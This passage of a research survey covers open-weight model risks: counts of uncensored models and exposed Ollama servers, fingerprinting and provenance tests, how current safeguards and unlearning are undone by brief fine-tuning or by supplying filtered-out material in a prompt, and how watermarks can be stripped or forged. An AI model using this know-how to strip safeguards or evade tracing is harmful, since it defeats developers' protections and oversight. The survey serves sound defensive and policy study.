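10a Labs also searched GitHub and found 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to a model without safeguards. It classed 411 of them, or 25 per cent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The other 75 per cent were ambiguous. The largest group was general chatbots, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs.

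Lin and colleagues found a much lower share. Two security professionals spent a week reviewing GitHub projects by hand and found 229 applications built on such models. They judged 14 of these, or 6 per cent, to be designed for malicious services, all for sexual role-play or storytelling. The gap between 6 and 25 per cent could reflect a real change over time, but the two teams also used different definitions, and Lin's team used human reviewers while the other used a language model. The 25 per cent figure is best treated as a rough estimate.

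Neither number measures harm. A GitHub project may have no users, and a criminal who writes a program for personal use has little reason to publish it. The sample could therefore contain too many boastful hobby projects and too few serious operations.

### Machines that answer from the open internet

A public repository shows only what people could be running. Security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet, to find out what some people are running, and published the results in January 2026 as *Silent Brothers*. They looked for computers running Ollama, a popular program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. Ollama normally accepts requests only from the computer it is installed on. Some owners change that setting, on purpose or by mistake, which lets anyone on the internet reach the model.

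Over 293 days, the researchers made 7.23 million observations of 175,108 such machines in 130 countries. Many disclosed which models they held, how the files were compressed, and whether the model could operate other software, which nearly half could. At least 201 were running standard instructions that told the model to ignore its safeguards. The premise that a private copy sends no signal is therefore false for these machines.

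About 13 per cent of the hosts, some 23,000 machines, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76 per cent of all observations. Another 36 per cent appeared exactly once. A government that wanted to contact the owners of exposed machines could concentrate on the frequently seen hosts, which it could find again. Hosts seen only once might no longer be at the same address by the time anyone followed up.

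The count of 175,108 may also be off for reasons other than hidden machines. Internet scans usually tell hosts apart by network address, and many home connections change address from time to time. If this scan worked the same way, it could have counted one laptop as several hosts, each seen only briefly, and several machines behind one office connection as a single host.

Finding a host also doesn't necessarily identify its owner. SentinelLABS could not determine what kind of network 16 to 19 per cent of hosts were on, depending on the classification, and it describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. The share of hosts with unknown owners is probably larger, because knowing that a host is on a home broadband network doesn't reveal whose home it is in. But an internet provider can often match an address to a customer if a court orders it to.

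The scan missed all machines that kept Ollama's default setting, were offline, or ran some other program, which are the ordinary ways to run a model privately. The exposed hosts are also unlikely to be typical, since a careful criminal would have good reason not to leave a machine open to strangers. The scan therefore gives only a minimum for the number of machines running open models, and we can't determine from it how much higher the true number is.

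### Estimating what nobody has seen

Capture-recapture is a statistical method for estimating the size of a population from incomplete counts. To estimate the number of fish, biologists catch some, mark them, put them back, and later check how many in a second catch are marked. If the first count finds n1 members of the population, the second finds n2, and m members appear in both, the total N is about n1 × n2 / m.

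Suppose that one scan finds 20,000 hosts, a second finds 15,000, and 6,000 appear in both. (These numbers are invented.) The second scan found 6,000 of the 20,000 hosts already known, or 30 per cent. If it was equally good at finding unknown hosts, then its 15,000 are also about 30 per cent of the total:

N ≈ 20,000 × 15,000 / 6,000 = 50,000

The two scans together found 29,000 different hosts, so about 21,000 escaped both.

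This calculation assumes that the population doesn't change between scans, that researchers can recognise a host when they see it again, and that each host has about the same chance of being found. The SentinelLABS data suggest that the last assumption would fail badly. If, for example, 10,000 hosts are nearly always on and 40,000 are rarely on, and each scan finds 90 per cent of the first group and 10 per cent of the second, each scan finds 13,000 hosts in total. About 8,500 appear in both scans, and 8,100 of those are from the group that is nearly always on. The formula then gives 13,000 × 13,000 / 8,500, or about 20,000 hosts, instead of the true 50,000. Changing addresses raise the estimate, because a host that returns under a new address looks like a new host and makes the overlap too small. Researchers can partly correct for both problems with more scans and better models of how hosts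 behave.

No such correction helps with machines that a scan can't reach. If the first example also included a million laptops running models offline, neither scan would find them, so n1, n2 and m would stay the same and the estimate would still be 50,000. The formula estimates only the number of hosts that the scans could have found.

The same limit applies to uploaded models. Someone could match the list from 10a Labs against the one from Lin and colleagues, adjusting for their different dates and definitions, to estimate how many models without safeguards on Hugging Face are missing from both. But a model with an ordinary name, no description and no record of the model it was built from would have almost no chance of appearing on either list, and a model kept only on a private disk would have no chance of appearing.

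To estimate the number of private copies, researchers would need a sample that can include them. They could ask randomly chosen people what they run on their own computers, or examine randomly chosen company machines with the owners' consent. Without locating any of their copies, a survey like that could give a decent estimate of how many ordinary users have a model. It would work much less well for people who use models to commit crimes, since they are few and would have good reason to lie.

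## Can marks or safeguards be built into a model so that they last?

A developer can release a model with a trait that identifies it later and with limits on what it will do. The identifying trait lasts fairly well. Researchers can recognise ordinary derivatives of the model with almost no risk of a false match, but they need the weights of both the original and the suspect model. The limits are less durable, and safeguards added at the end of training usually fail after brief retraining. A model that never learned the dangerous material resists retraining much longer, but anyone can supply that material in a prompt.

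### Marks that the developer plants

The simplest mark is a planted behaviour. The developer makes up a secret question and an odd answer, trains the model until it reliably gives that answer, and releases the weights. If the developer later suspects that a product uses the model, they can ask the product the secret question. An unrelated model would almost never give the same answer, so a match is strong evidence that the product is built on the developer's model. The developer only needs a way to message the product, not access to its weights.

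But further training can overwrite the behaviour. *LLM Fingerprinting via Semantically Conditioned Watermarks* (2025) compares two earlier planted fingerprints with a new one on three small language models. Fine-tuning erased one of the earlier fingerprints from all three models. It erased the other from two, and in the third that fingerprint worked only 40 per cent of the time. The new one survived every test. It ties a faint statistical pattern to a whole domain of conversation instead of a few fixed questions, so later training probably has more to erase. Its designers ran these tests themselves, so the result needs outside confirmation.

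A developer can also write a signal into the weights. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) describes a scheme in which a secret key selects weights scattered across the model, and the developer sets them to encode a pattern. Anyone with the key can later read those weights and calculate how closely they correlate with the original pattern. The developer also trains the network to be very sensitive to changes in the marked weights, so that fine-tuning changes them little.

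Such a signal can survive a lot of alteration. Suppose it uses 10,000 weights. In an unmarked model, the correlation would average zero and rarely stray more than 0.03 from it. If later changes to a marked model reduced the correlation from 1 to 0.1, the mark would still be unmistakable. *Towards the Resistance of Neural Network Watermarking to Fine-tuning* (2025) reports a mark that stayed stable through fine-tuning and was detected every time after two other kinds of alteration.

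But reading the signal requires access to the weights, which a company running a copied model on its own servers can keep private. Casper and colleagues add that even the more robust marks remain vulnerable to distillation and to several kinds of alteration used together.

Some researchers have tried to build a watermark for a model's outputs into its weights. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) lists four common changes that such a watermark would have to survive: lowering the precision of the weights, deleting some of them, merging the model with others, and fine-tuning it. Casper and colleagues say that any of these can make existing watermarks undetectable. The first watermark designed specifically to survive merging appeared only in July 2026, in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*.

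Developers have to add a mark before they release a model, and few seem to do so. Casper and colleagues surveyed the technical reports of prominent open models in October 2025, and none of the reports mentioned a technique for tracing provenance. To recognise an unmarked model, investigators need traits that nobody added on purpose.

### Comparing two sets of weights

Heritage inference uses such natural traits to tell whether one model descends from another. It works because developers start training from random numbers, and two models that start from different numbers end up with different internals, even if they learn from the same text. A fine-tuned model starts with its parent's internals, and fine-tuning changes them only a little.

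Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, turned this into a formal test. Their null hypothesis, the assumption they try to reject, is that the two models' weights are independent because training began from separate random starting points. Each layer of a language model contains thousands of small computing units, and in unrelated models their positions are a matter of chance. Unit 17 of one model therefore has no special resemblance to unit 17 of an unrelated model, whereas unit 17 of a fine-tuned copy still resembles its parent's.

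The test has four steps:

1. Measure how similar each unit in a layer is to every unit in the same layer of the other model.
2. Pair up the units so that the total similarity is as high as possible.
3. Calculate how well the pairing preserves the original order, using Spearman's rank correlation: ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (h(h² − 1)). Here h is the number of units, and d is the difference between a unit's position and its partner's.
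4. Convert ρ into a p-value, the probability of a result at least this strong if the models were independent, and combine the p-values from all the layers.

ρ equals 1 if every unit pairs with its own counterpart, because every d is then zero. If the models are unrelated, ρ is close to 0. With 10,000 units, it would rarely exceed 0.03 by chance, so the two cases are easy to tell apart.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 public models with the same design as Meta's Llama 7B. Of the 210 possible pairs, 69 are related, and all 69 gave extremely small p-values. The test detected the relationship even when a derivative had been trained on another 750 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), more than a third of the amount used to train its parent. The researchers also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, derives from Llama 2. To check for false alarms,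 they trained two models in almost the same way on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly found no relationship.

These p-values are exact only if nobody has disguised the copy. Zhu and colleagues built a second test for disguised copies and models with different designs. It has no mathematical guarantee, but in practice its results looked like chance for the 141 unrelated pairs and were close to zero for the related pairs. It still detected a derivative after the researchers replaced one of its layers with a newly trained one.

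Neither test detects distillation. A distilled model learns from another model's answers but starts from its own random weights, so Zhu and colleagues count it as independent. Comparing weights therefore won't help a developer show that a rival trained on answers from the developer's model.

Other kinds of similarity are weaker evidence of copying. In *Who Built This Model?*, Chen, Shang and Liu (2026) measured the overall size of the weights in each layer and compared how it changes from the first layer to the last. Across more than 110 pairs of models, their method distinguished siblings, such as two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from unrelated models, which two earlier methods had often failed to do. Siblings show similar patterns because they share a design and a training recipe, although neither was derived from the other. A close match could therefore mean that two models have the same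 maker, or perhaps just that they were made with similar methods.

*modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) says that in July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between layer profiles of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Unrelated pairs usually score between 0.3 and 0.7. Huawei denied that its model was a derivative, the analysis was taken offline, and no neutral party could rerun it. The correlation was suspiciously high, but it wasn't a p-value, and readers had no agreed way to convert it into the probability that Huawei had copied the model.

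### Testing a model through its answers

A company that has built a product on someone else's model may let the public use it without releasing the weights. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test for this situation. They send the same random prompts to the suspect model and its possible parent, and record the proportion μ on which both produce the same next token. They then do the same with control models known to be unrelated, which gives a proportion μᵢ for each.

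The null hypothesis for each control is that μ ≤ μᵢ, meaning that the suspect agrees with its supposed parent no more often than with the control. The test statistic is the usual one for comparing two proportions:

z = (μ − μᵢ) / √(2p(1 − p) / T)

Here T is the number of prompts and p is the average of the two proportions. If the suspect agrees with the possible parent on 50 per cent of 1,000 prompts and with a control on 40 per cent, z is about 4.5, and a gap that large would arise by chance about once in 300,000 times. The researchers declare a match only if the suspect agrees significantly more with the possible parent than with every control, after correcting for running many tests.

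The method was tested on two collections totalling more than 600 models. With 3,000 prompts per model, 90 to 95 per cent of the matches it declared were correct (precision), and it found 80 to 90 per cent of the true derivatives (recall). With more carefully chosen prompts, 500 per model gave similar results.

The test's precision fell as the number of prompts rose. More data normally makes a statistical test more reliable, but this one measures similarity rather than descent. With enough prompts, it picks up faint resemblances between models that merely learned from similar text. In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that independently trained models can behave more like each other than like their own derivatives. The test's precision therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls. When Nikolić and colleagues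 used only four controls picked at random, precision fell to 55 per cent on one collection and below 10 per cent on the other, which contained more specialised models.

#### Results from 2026

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026), in *Stemma*, reran the Nikolić test on 770 pairs drawn from 56 public models. The test had an AUC of 0.556, where AUC is the probability that a related pair scores higher than an unrelated one, and 0.5 is chance. The low score was mostly due to prompt formatting. Half of the original models had no chat training, so the researchers sent them plain text, while many of the suspects received the same text in chatbot formatting. For those originals, the test did no better than chance. When every model received plain text, the overall AUC rose to 0.988. The test works well when the prompt formats match, but an investigator testing someone else's product often can't control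 how it formats a prompt.

Stemma, a method for detecting whether two models are related, uses multiple-choice questions so that differences in wording and format matter less. It looks for questions that the original model consistently gets wrong, in a way that an unrelated model doesn't. Competent models share many right answers, but sharing an unusual set of mistakes suggests a common origin, much as it suggests copying in an exam. The investigator asks the suspect model 40 such questions, each with its options in four different orders. Stemma found 87.8 per cent of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of unrelated ones. When its developers varied the instructions and settings under which the models ran, it found 93.5 per cent.

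Kuditipudi and colleagues also avoid the problem of similar training data, by using the order of that data. Language models remember text better when it appears late in training, and developers usually shuffle their training text at random. The null hypothesis is that the suspect model is independent of that random order. The test again uses Spearman's rank correlation, this time between the probability that the suspect assigns to each training example and the point at which the example appeared. An unrelated model should show no systematic correlation, even if it was trained on exactly the same text. The test gave p-values of roughly 1 in 100 million or less for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned models. It only works if the developer kept a record of the training order, which an outsider usually can't reconstruct.

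The table shows what an investigator needs for each kind of test.

| Test | From the original | From the suspect | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted question | The secret question and answer | Replies to prompts | Older marks mostly lost after fine-tuning |
| Signal in the weights | The secret key | Weights | Stable under fine-tuning in designers' tests |
| Zhu and colleagues | Weights | Weights | All 69 related pairs found among 210 |
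| Nikolić and colleagues | Replies to prompts, plus control models | Replies to prompts | 90–95% precision, 80–90% recall |
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores for possible next tokens | Replies to multiple-choice questions | 87.8% found at 1% false alarms |
| Kuditipudi and colleagues | Order of the training data | Probabilities for chosen texts, or estimates from its replies | Very small p-values for all but six of 40+ models |

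### Searching two million models

A test that works well on one suspected model can produce mostly false matches when used to search a large repository. Suppose a repository holds 2 million models, of which 500 descend from the model an investigator is looking for. The test detects 90 per cent of true derivatives and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other models. It finds 450 of the 500 but also flags about 2,000 unrelated models, so only about 18 per cent of its flags are correct.

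That false-alarm rate is optimistic. At Stemma's published rates, the same search would produce 439 correct flags and about 20,000 false ones, so only about 2 per cent of the flags would be correct. Nikolić and colleagues' precision of 90 per cent or more doesn't apply to real repositories either, because derivatives made up most of the models in their larger collection. In a real repository, the descendants of any particular model are usually rare.

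The investigator could run a second test on the flagged models. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were independent of the first test's, it would still flag 405 of the true derivatives and only about two of the models flagged by mistake. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, since two models that learned from similar text may look related in any test based on their answers.

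Comparing weights is a much better solution, and repositories make the weights available. With an exact p-value, the investigator can set the threshold for a match at, for example, one in a billion. The expected number of false matches across 2 million unrelated models is then 0.002, and Zhu and colleagues' related pairs would still have met the threshold easily. The base-rate problem is therefore serious for chatbots that show only their answers, but fairly mild for public files that nobody has disguised.

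The remaining obstacle is the amount of work. Casper and colleagues point out that charting all the relationships among models on a site like Hugging Face would take millions of comparisons, and that thousands of new models may arrive each day. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool reduces the work by reading only a small sample of each model's weights, 100 to 300 megabytes instead of about 15 gigabytes for a model with 7 billion weights. Sampling takes about two minutes per model, so one computer would need more than seven years to sample 2 million models, but 100 computers could do it in a month. The search would be useful because more than 60 per cent of models on Hugging Face list no parent.

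Bin Adil and Aamir tested their tool on 15 models and got no false matches in 107 comparisons with unrelated models. The result is encouraging, but the test was too small to be conclusive. A tool with a true false-alarm rate of 1 per cent would have about a one-in-three chance of getting the same result, yet it would wrongly flag about 20,000 models in a search of 2 million. Bin Adil and Aamir's tool also made progress on merged models, which earlier methods had failed on. For one merge with a published recipe, it recovered each parent's share to within about one percentage point.

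### No test without a suspect

All these methods test whether one model is related to another, and an investigator can use them only on a model within reach. Investigators can get the weights of a model in a public repository and the replies of a commercial chatbot, but they can get neither from a copy on a private disk, however good its fingerprint. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* compares these techniques to fingerprinting in criminal forensics. The comparison is apt, because police can use a fingerprint to link a suspect to a crime but not to find out where the suspect lives.

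The closest to an exception is a test that needs only a model's outputs, which may circulate even when the model doesn't. *Fingerprints Run in the Family* (2026) describes a method that recognises image generators from sets of eight images, with an accuracy (AUC) of 0.89 on 29 previously unseen generators. It usually traced lightly modified generators back to the original model, but rarely did so after heavy fine-tuning for a particular style. This is a serious gap for investigators of abuse images, because offenders favour modified generators. Even a successful match identifies only the family of models, not the person or machine that produced the images.

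These studies also mostly leave out what a careful adversary could do. Nikolić and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues both assume that the suspect model's owner isn't trying to evade the particular test, and the UK AI Security Institute expects that people can get round provenance techniques with some effort. These techniques should work best against companies that break a licence through carelessness or count on nobody checking. Zhang and colleagues warn against accusing anyone based on a score alone. In a lawsuit, a developer would also want licence records and other documents.

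### How long a safeguard survives retraining

Being able to recognize a model doesn't stop anyone from using it to cause harm. To prevent that, the developer has to make the weights themselves less useful for harm, in a way that survives tampering (altering the weights to change the model's safeguards or abilities).

Developers add most safeguards by further training a model that already has the dangerous knowledge. Refusal training teaches the model to decline certain requests. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge, or at least make it hard to reach. In some tamper-resistant methods, the developer simulates attacks during training and adjusts the model so that later attempts to retrain it for harm make little progress.

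So far, none of these safeguards has lasted long. The UK AI Security Institute says that people can undo current tamper-resistant methods in minutes with dozens of training examples. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. Casper and colleagues write that designers of defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples. They add that when other researchers test such defences, the best hold out for only several hundred steps of retraining.

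Those two figures use different units. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a batch of examples. With 16 examples per batch, 300 steps would involve up to 4,800 examples, so part of the gap between designers and outside testers may come from how they count. But part of the gap is real, because designers tend to prepare a model for a narrow range of attacks, and defences that withstand those have failed against others. Defences that survive several rounds of retraining also tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, which gives users a reason to choose a different model.

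The number of training steps a defence withstands is a poor measure of protection. Casper and colleagues estimate that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A defence that lasted ten times longer would then still cost only hundreds of dollars to break. The main obstacle might be finding suitable training data or knowing how to use it, but researchers haven't established how much either slows people down. Once one capable person removes a safeguard and uploads the result, others can use it without doing that work themselves, and thousands of such models are already public.

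Tamper resistance might be more useful against accidents than against attacks. Tse and colleagues note that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. For example, a company that adapts a model for customer service may lose protections it wanted to keep. Since nobody is attacking the model, a defence that survives a few hundred steps of fine-tuning might be enough for a light adaptation.

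Developers have been slow to adopt these methods. None of the technical reports in Casper and colleagues' 2025 survey mentioned tamper-resistant training. OpenAI was the only developer that reported retraining a model, gpt-oss, to be harmful before releasing it, to see what an attacker could achieve.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

A developer can also try to prevent the model from learning dangerous material. An attacker then has to teach the model the subject instead of just bypassing safeguards on material it has already learned.

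In a 2025 collaboration between the UK AI Security Institute, EleutherAI and the University of Oxford, Kyle O'Brien and colleagues used a multi-stage filter to remove text related to biological threats from training data, then trained language models on what was left. They then retrained these models on the missing subject, as an attacker might, and compared them with models that had received their defences after ordinary training. According to the UK AI Security Institute, filtering was more than ten times as effective at resisting the attack, and it didn't noticeably harm the models' other abilities. Casper and colleagues count these among the models that can resist thousands of steps of retraining.

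The filter used less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model. For a training run that cost $50 million in computing, that would be under $500,000. The filter discarded many harmless documents, which did little damage in the experiment but could matter more for a developer selling a model to biologists.

The protection failed when the researchers put the missing information in the prompt, for example as a passage from a textbook or scientific paper. The filtered model could then answer questions about biological threats. Nobody can monitor a private copy for such prompts. Many models can now search the web, so users may not need to find the passage themselves.

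Filtering may still put a model at a disadvantage. Human experts are better than novices at finding technical information and judging what matters, and the same could be true of models. Answering a question about a passage is also much easier than guiding someone through a long project in which things go wrong. Casper and colleagues say that, to their knowledge, nobody has directly tested whether a large model that can only search for information on a subject does as well on realistic tasks as one that learned the subject in training. Without such a test, it is hard to say how well filtering protects against a determined user.

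O'Brien and colleagues also found that some unlearning methods stopped a model from using dangerous information in a prompt, but tampering undid them. A developer could combine unlearning with filtering, but an attacker could still remove the unlearning and then supply the information in a prompt. No known safeguard withstands both steps.

#### Where filtering works

How well filtering training data works depends on the kind of harm. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works best for whole areas of science or engineering, where competence depends on a large body of specialised text. It has done less to prevent toxic language or to make models refuse harmful requests, and one study found it ineffective for narrower scientific topics. Success also depends on how the filtering is done. OpenAI's researchers examined filtering in gpt-oss and found that it hadn't worked.

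Computer hacking is particularly hard to filter out of training data because attack and defence rely on much the same knowledge. Removing that knowledge could make the model worse at programming, one of its most valuable uses. It is also unclear whether a model can learn a dangerous ability by combining information from documents that each look harmless.

Developers have to filter data before training, which can take months. If they discover that the filter missed something, they may have to train the model again from the beginning. Filtering also doesn't affect models that are already public, and it offers no protection against a user who can download an equally capable unfiltered model. Even so, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) describe careful selection of training data as "currently the safeguard hardest to strip out after release".

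### Locked and divided models

Some developers might prefer to give users only part of a model, or a copy that runs only under certain conditions. Casper and colleagues discuss three ways to do this.

Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips, so that a copied file is useless on any other machine. Software companies already use similar protection. But every user would need the right hardware, which would exclude many of the researchers and small firms that benefit most from open models. Someone would also have to maintain the system as chips and models changed. Casper and colleagues expect hardware locking to help only in niche applications.

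In a split deployment, the user's machine runs some of the model's layers and the developer's server runs the rest. The developer can then refuse service, much as it could with a hosted model. Splitting the model makes it slower, because the two machines have to exchange data for every token it produces. An attacker may also be able to reconstruct the hidden layers by studying what goes into them and what comes out, which is easy when the hidden part is small. Researchers don't yet know how much of a large model a developer would have to hold back to make reconstruction too expensive.

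A developer could also release the weights in encrypted form and remain the only one able to prepare inputs for them. Current methods work on models with tens of millions of weights, while gpt-oss-120b has about 120 billion.

None of these is an open-weight release in the usual sense, because users can't run the whole model independently. Casper and colleagues suggest them as intermediate stages, during which a developer could watch how people use a model and still reverse the release. The developer would lose that control once it published the complete, unlocked weights.

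## Can AI-generated text and images be traced to their source?

An investigator often has only an output, such as a faked photograph or a suspicious essay, and no model to test. The output may still carry evidence of its origin. An AI provider can hide a statistical signal in it (a watermark) or attach a signed record to the file (signed metadata). If the provider did neither, a detector may still find traces that AI generation tends to leave in text and images.

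A watermark or signature can identify the company whose system produced an item, and the company's logs might then lead to an account. A detector usually shows only that AI probably made the item. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's image watermark, points out that even a perfectly reliable detector wouldn't necessarily establish where an item came from.

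### A watermark in text

A language model writes one token at a time, each chosen from a list of likely options. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer et al., 2023) introduced the standard watermark. The watermarking software uses a secret key and the preceding token to divide the vocabulary into favoured and unfavoured tokens, then nudges the model towards the favoured ones. The division changes at every step, so readers see nothing odd. Anyone with the key can check text for the watermark by repeating the divisions and counting the favoured tokens, without needing the model.

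The null hypothesis is that the writer didn't know the key, so that favoured tokens appear only as often as chance would produce them. The test statistic is:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

G is the number of favoured tokens, T is the length of the text in tokens, and g is the share of tokens that would be favoured by chance. The top line is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the bottom line is the standard deviation of their number.

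In a text of 200 tokens with g = 0.5, chance would produce about 100 favoured tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7.1. If the detector counts 130, z is 4.2, a score that a writer without the key would reach about once in 90,000 texts. If heavy editing reduces the count to 115, z falls to 2.1, which the same writer would reach about once in 60 texts.

Suppose a university checks 10,000 short answers of this length. Students wrote 9,500 themselves and produced the other 500 by heavily editing text from a watermarked model. A threshold of 2.1 catches about half of the 500 but also flags about 160 honest students, so roughly two in five accusations are false. A threshold of 4.2 makes even one false accusation unlikely, but it catches only about eight of the 500.

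The problem shrinks in longer texts, because z grows with the square root of the length. An 800-token text edited just as heavily would contain about 460 favoured tokens, which brings z back to 4.2. A full-length essay is much easier to judge than a paragraph, and a social media post may be too short to judge at all.

The false-alarm rates are accurate only if each token is like an independent coin toss. A text that repeats one phrase fifty times doesn't meet that condition and could get a high score by accident, so a well-designed detector counts each distinct phrase once. The watermark is also weak when only one continuation is plausible, as in a famous quotation or a lot of computer code, because the nudge then has little effect.

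Google's text watermark, SynthID-Text, relies on the same idea but picks tokens differently. Dathathri and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2024 that, in a test on nearly 20 million responses from Google's Gemini chatbot, users rated marked and unmarked answers about equally well.

#### Forged marks and innocent users

A watermark detector that rarely produces accidental matches can still be fooled deliberately. Lin, Shahabi and Song explain in *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) that the usual guarantee against false matches covers only text written independently of the watermark's key, which excludes text by anyone who has read watermarked text. Someone might put a company's watermark on harmful text to frame the company, and an honest person who thoroughly reworked a chatbot's answer might set off the detector.

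The three researchers designed a watermark whose detector flags text only if it closely resembles something the marked model produced. In one version, the detector also recovers the original passage, so an accused student could see what they had supposedly copied and dispute the accusation. The guarantee covers only edits that substitute one symbol for another.

Even a genuine watermark may be weak evidence of what the accused person did. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *Beyond "AI-Generated" Labels*, describe researchers who use a model to reorganise an introduction but supply all the evidence and arguments themselves. A watermark wouldn't distinguish their paper from one that a model had written from scratch, nor would it show whether the paper's claims are true. Germani and Spitale accept that watermarks are useful against spam networks and other automated publishing, where nobody needs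 to know how much a human contributed.

### How much alteration a watermark can survive

Hanlin Zhang and colleagues proved in *Watermarks in the Sand* (2023) that no watermark can withstand every attacker, given two assumptions. The attacker can tell whether an altered output is as good as the original, and can make small changes that often preserve quality and could together lead to a wide range of other good outputs. Such an attacker doesn't need the key or even need to know which watermark the provider used.

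The first assumption is plausible for most essays and pictures, since judging one is easier than making one. It is less plausible for a long technical document in which the attacker couldn't spot an error. The researchers argue that both assumptions will become easier to satisfy as models improve. But the theorem doesn't establish how much work removing a watermark would take, and it doesn't rule out watermarks that survive limited changes.

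Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, give an exact limit for one important family of watermarks. In these, the provider hides a string of symbols in the output and the detector looks for traces of it. If there are q possible symbols, no such watermark can reliably survive once changes affect more than this fraction of them:

1 − 1/q

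For a string of bits, q is 2 and the limit is one half. For four symbols, it is three quarters.

To see why, suppose random noise replaces every hidden bit with the result of a coin toss. About half of the bits change and the rest match only by chance, so the string no longer has any connection with the original. A detector that still recognised it would have to recognise random strings in general, so it would also flag unmarked content. Accepting more false alarms doesn't help much, because beyond the limit, a detector that wrongly flags half of all random strings still misses about half of the marked ones.

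The proof assumes changes affect each symbol independently. Attackers who can coordinate their changes are at least as powerful, so the limit holds for them too. Francati and colleagues also built codes that survive independent changes to any smaller fraction, so nobody can prove a stricter limit for that case.

Removing the mark from a text usually takes extensive rewriting, according to Francati and colleagues, whereas an image can lose its mark without looking any different. Changing half of the hidden bits therefore doesn't always mean changing half of the visible content. This makes deceptive images harder to identify, because a forger may be able to remove the mark without visibly altering the image.

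Neither theorem implies that watermarks fail in ordinary use. Most people who repost a picture aren't trying to hide where it came from, so the watermark only has to survive the changes they and their apps make to the file. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and aim to make the main attacks difficult and expensive.

### Signed metadata

The leading standard for signed metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. The software that creates a file writes a statement of how it was made and computes a hash of the whole content. It then signs both with a private key that only the provider holds. Anyone can check the signature with the provider's public key, and if someone has changed the file since it was signed, the hash no longer matches and the check fails.

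A valid signature is better evidence than a watermark because checking it doesn't require choosing a threshold, and forging it without the private key is practically impossible. Camera makers can also use the standard to sign genuine photographs, so a newspaper can confirm that a picture is real instead of trying to prove that others are fake.

Signed metadata can be lost because it is stored alongside the image rather than in it. Gowal and colleagues note that people and programs often strip metadata by accident. A screenshot, for example, is a new file without the old record. An investigator can therefore learn almost nothing from a missing signature, and text copied out of a chat window can't carry a signature at all. Watermarks and signed metadata work best together, since the watermark may survive when the metadata is lost.

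### Detectors for unmarked content

Detectors work without the provider's help, so they are often the only option for output from an unmarked open-weight model. Early detectors were inaccurate. OpenAI released one for text in January 2023 that recognised 26 per cent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human text. The company withdrew it that July. In the same year, Weixin Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers. On average, the detectors classed 61 per cent of the essays as machine-written, probably because they treated a limited vocabulary as a sign of machine writing.

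Newer detectors are much better. Brian Jabarian and Alex Imas of the University of Chicago audited several in 2025 and found that the best made almost no errors on medium and long passages. Still, Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues judged in the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), drafted for the European Union, that detectors for unmarked content were not yet mature enough to meet the legal requirements. The two findings are compatible because the Code also covers images, audio and video, and requires methods to work even when people try to evade them.

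#### A limit on detectors and a reply

Sadasivan and colleagues argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) that detection would get harder as models improved. They proved a limit on the AUC of any detector, which here is the probability that it gives a random machine text a higher score than a random human text:

AUC ≤ 1/2 + D − D²/2

D is the total variation distance between machine and human writing, which is the largest possible difference between the probability that a machine text has some property and the probability that a human text has it. D is 0 if the two kinds of writing are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. When D is 0.9, the best possible detector could have an AUC of 0.995, which is excellent. When D is 0.5, the limit is 0.875, and when D is 0.1, it is 0.595, not much better than a coin toss.

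The theorem is correct, but it is alarming only if D is small. Sadasivan and colleagues expect D to shrink because better models can imitate people more closely, but this is an empirical prediction, not part of the proof. Companies train chatbots to be helpful and clear, not to write like a randomly chosen person, so a better model could easily have a more distinctive style.

Chakraborty and colleagues replied in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) that the limit applies to a single sample. If a detector gets many independent samples from the same source, small differences between human and machine writing add up, and the detector's error rate falls exponentially with the number of samples. More samples would be useless only if human and machine writing were identical.

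Suppose 55 per cent of machine-written posts have some feature, compared with 45 per cent of human posts. An investigator who judges a single post by this feature is wrong 45 per cent of the time. Checking whether more than half of 100 posts from an account have the feature reduces the error rate to about 16 per cent, and with 1,000 posts it falls below 1 in 1,000. The number of samples needed grows roughly with 1/D², where D is the difference between machine and human writing, so halving D means collecting four times as many.

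Both results can therefore be true, and they apply to different cases. A teacher with one short essay may be stuck, while a platform with a year of posts from a suspected bot has a good chance. But the reply depends on all the samples coming from one kind of source. An account whose owner writes some posts and generates others is harder to classify, and the sentences of one essay are not independent of each other. (Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to some dependent samples, at the price of needing more of them.)

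### Estimating the AI share of many texts

Researchers can estimate how much of a large collection of text AI has written without correctly identifying every item. They need only know how often their detector errs. If it flags a fraction r of the collection, recognises a fraction t of AI texts and wrongly flags a fraction f of human texts, the AI share s is:

s = (r − f) / (t − f)

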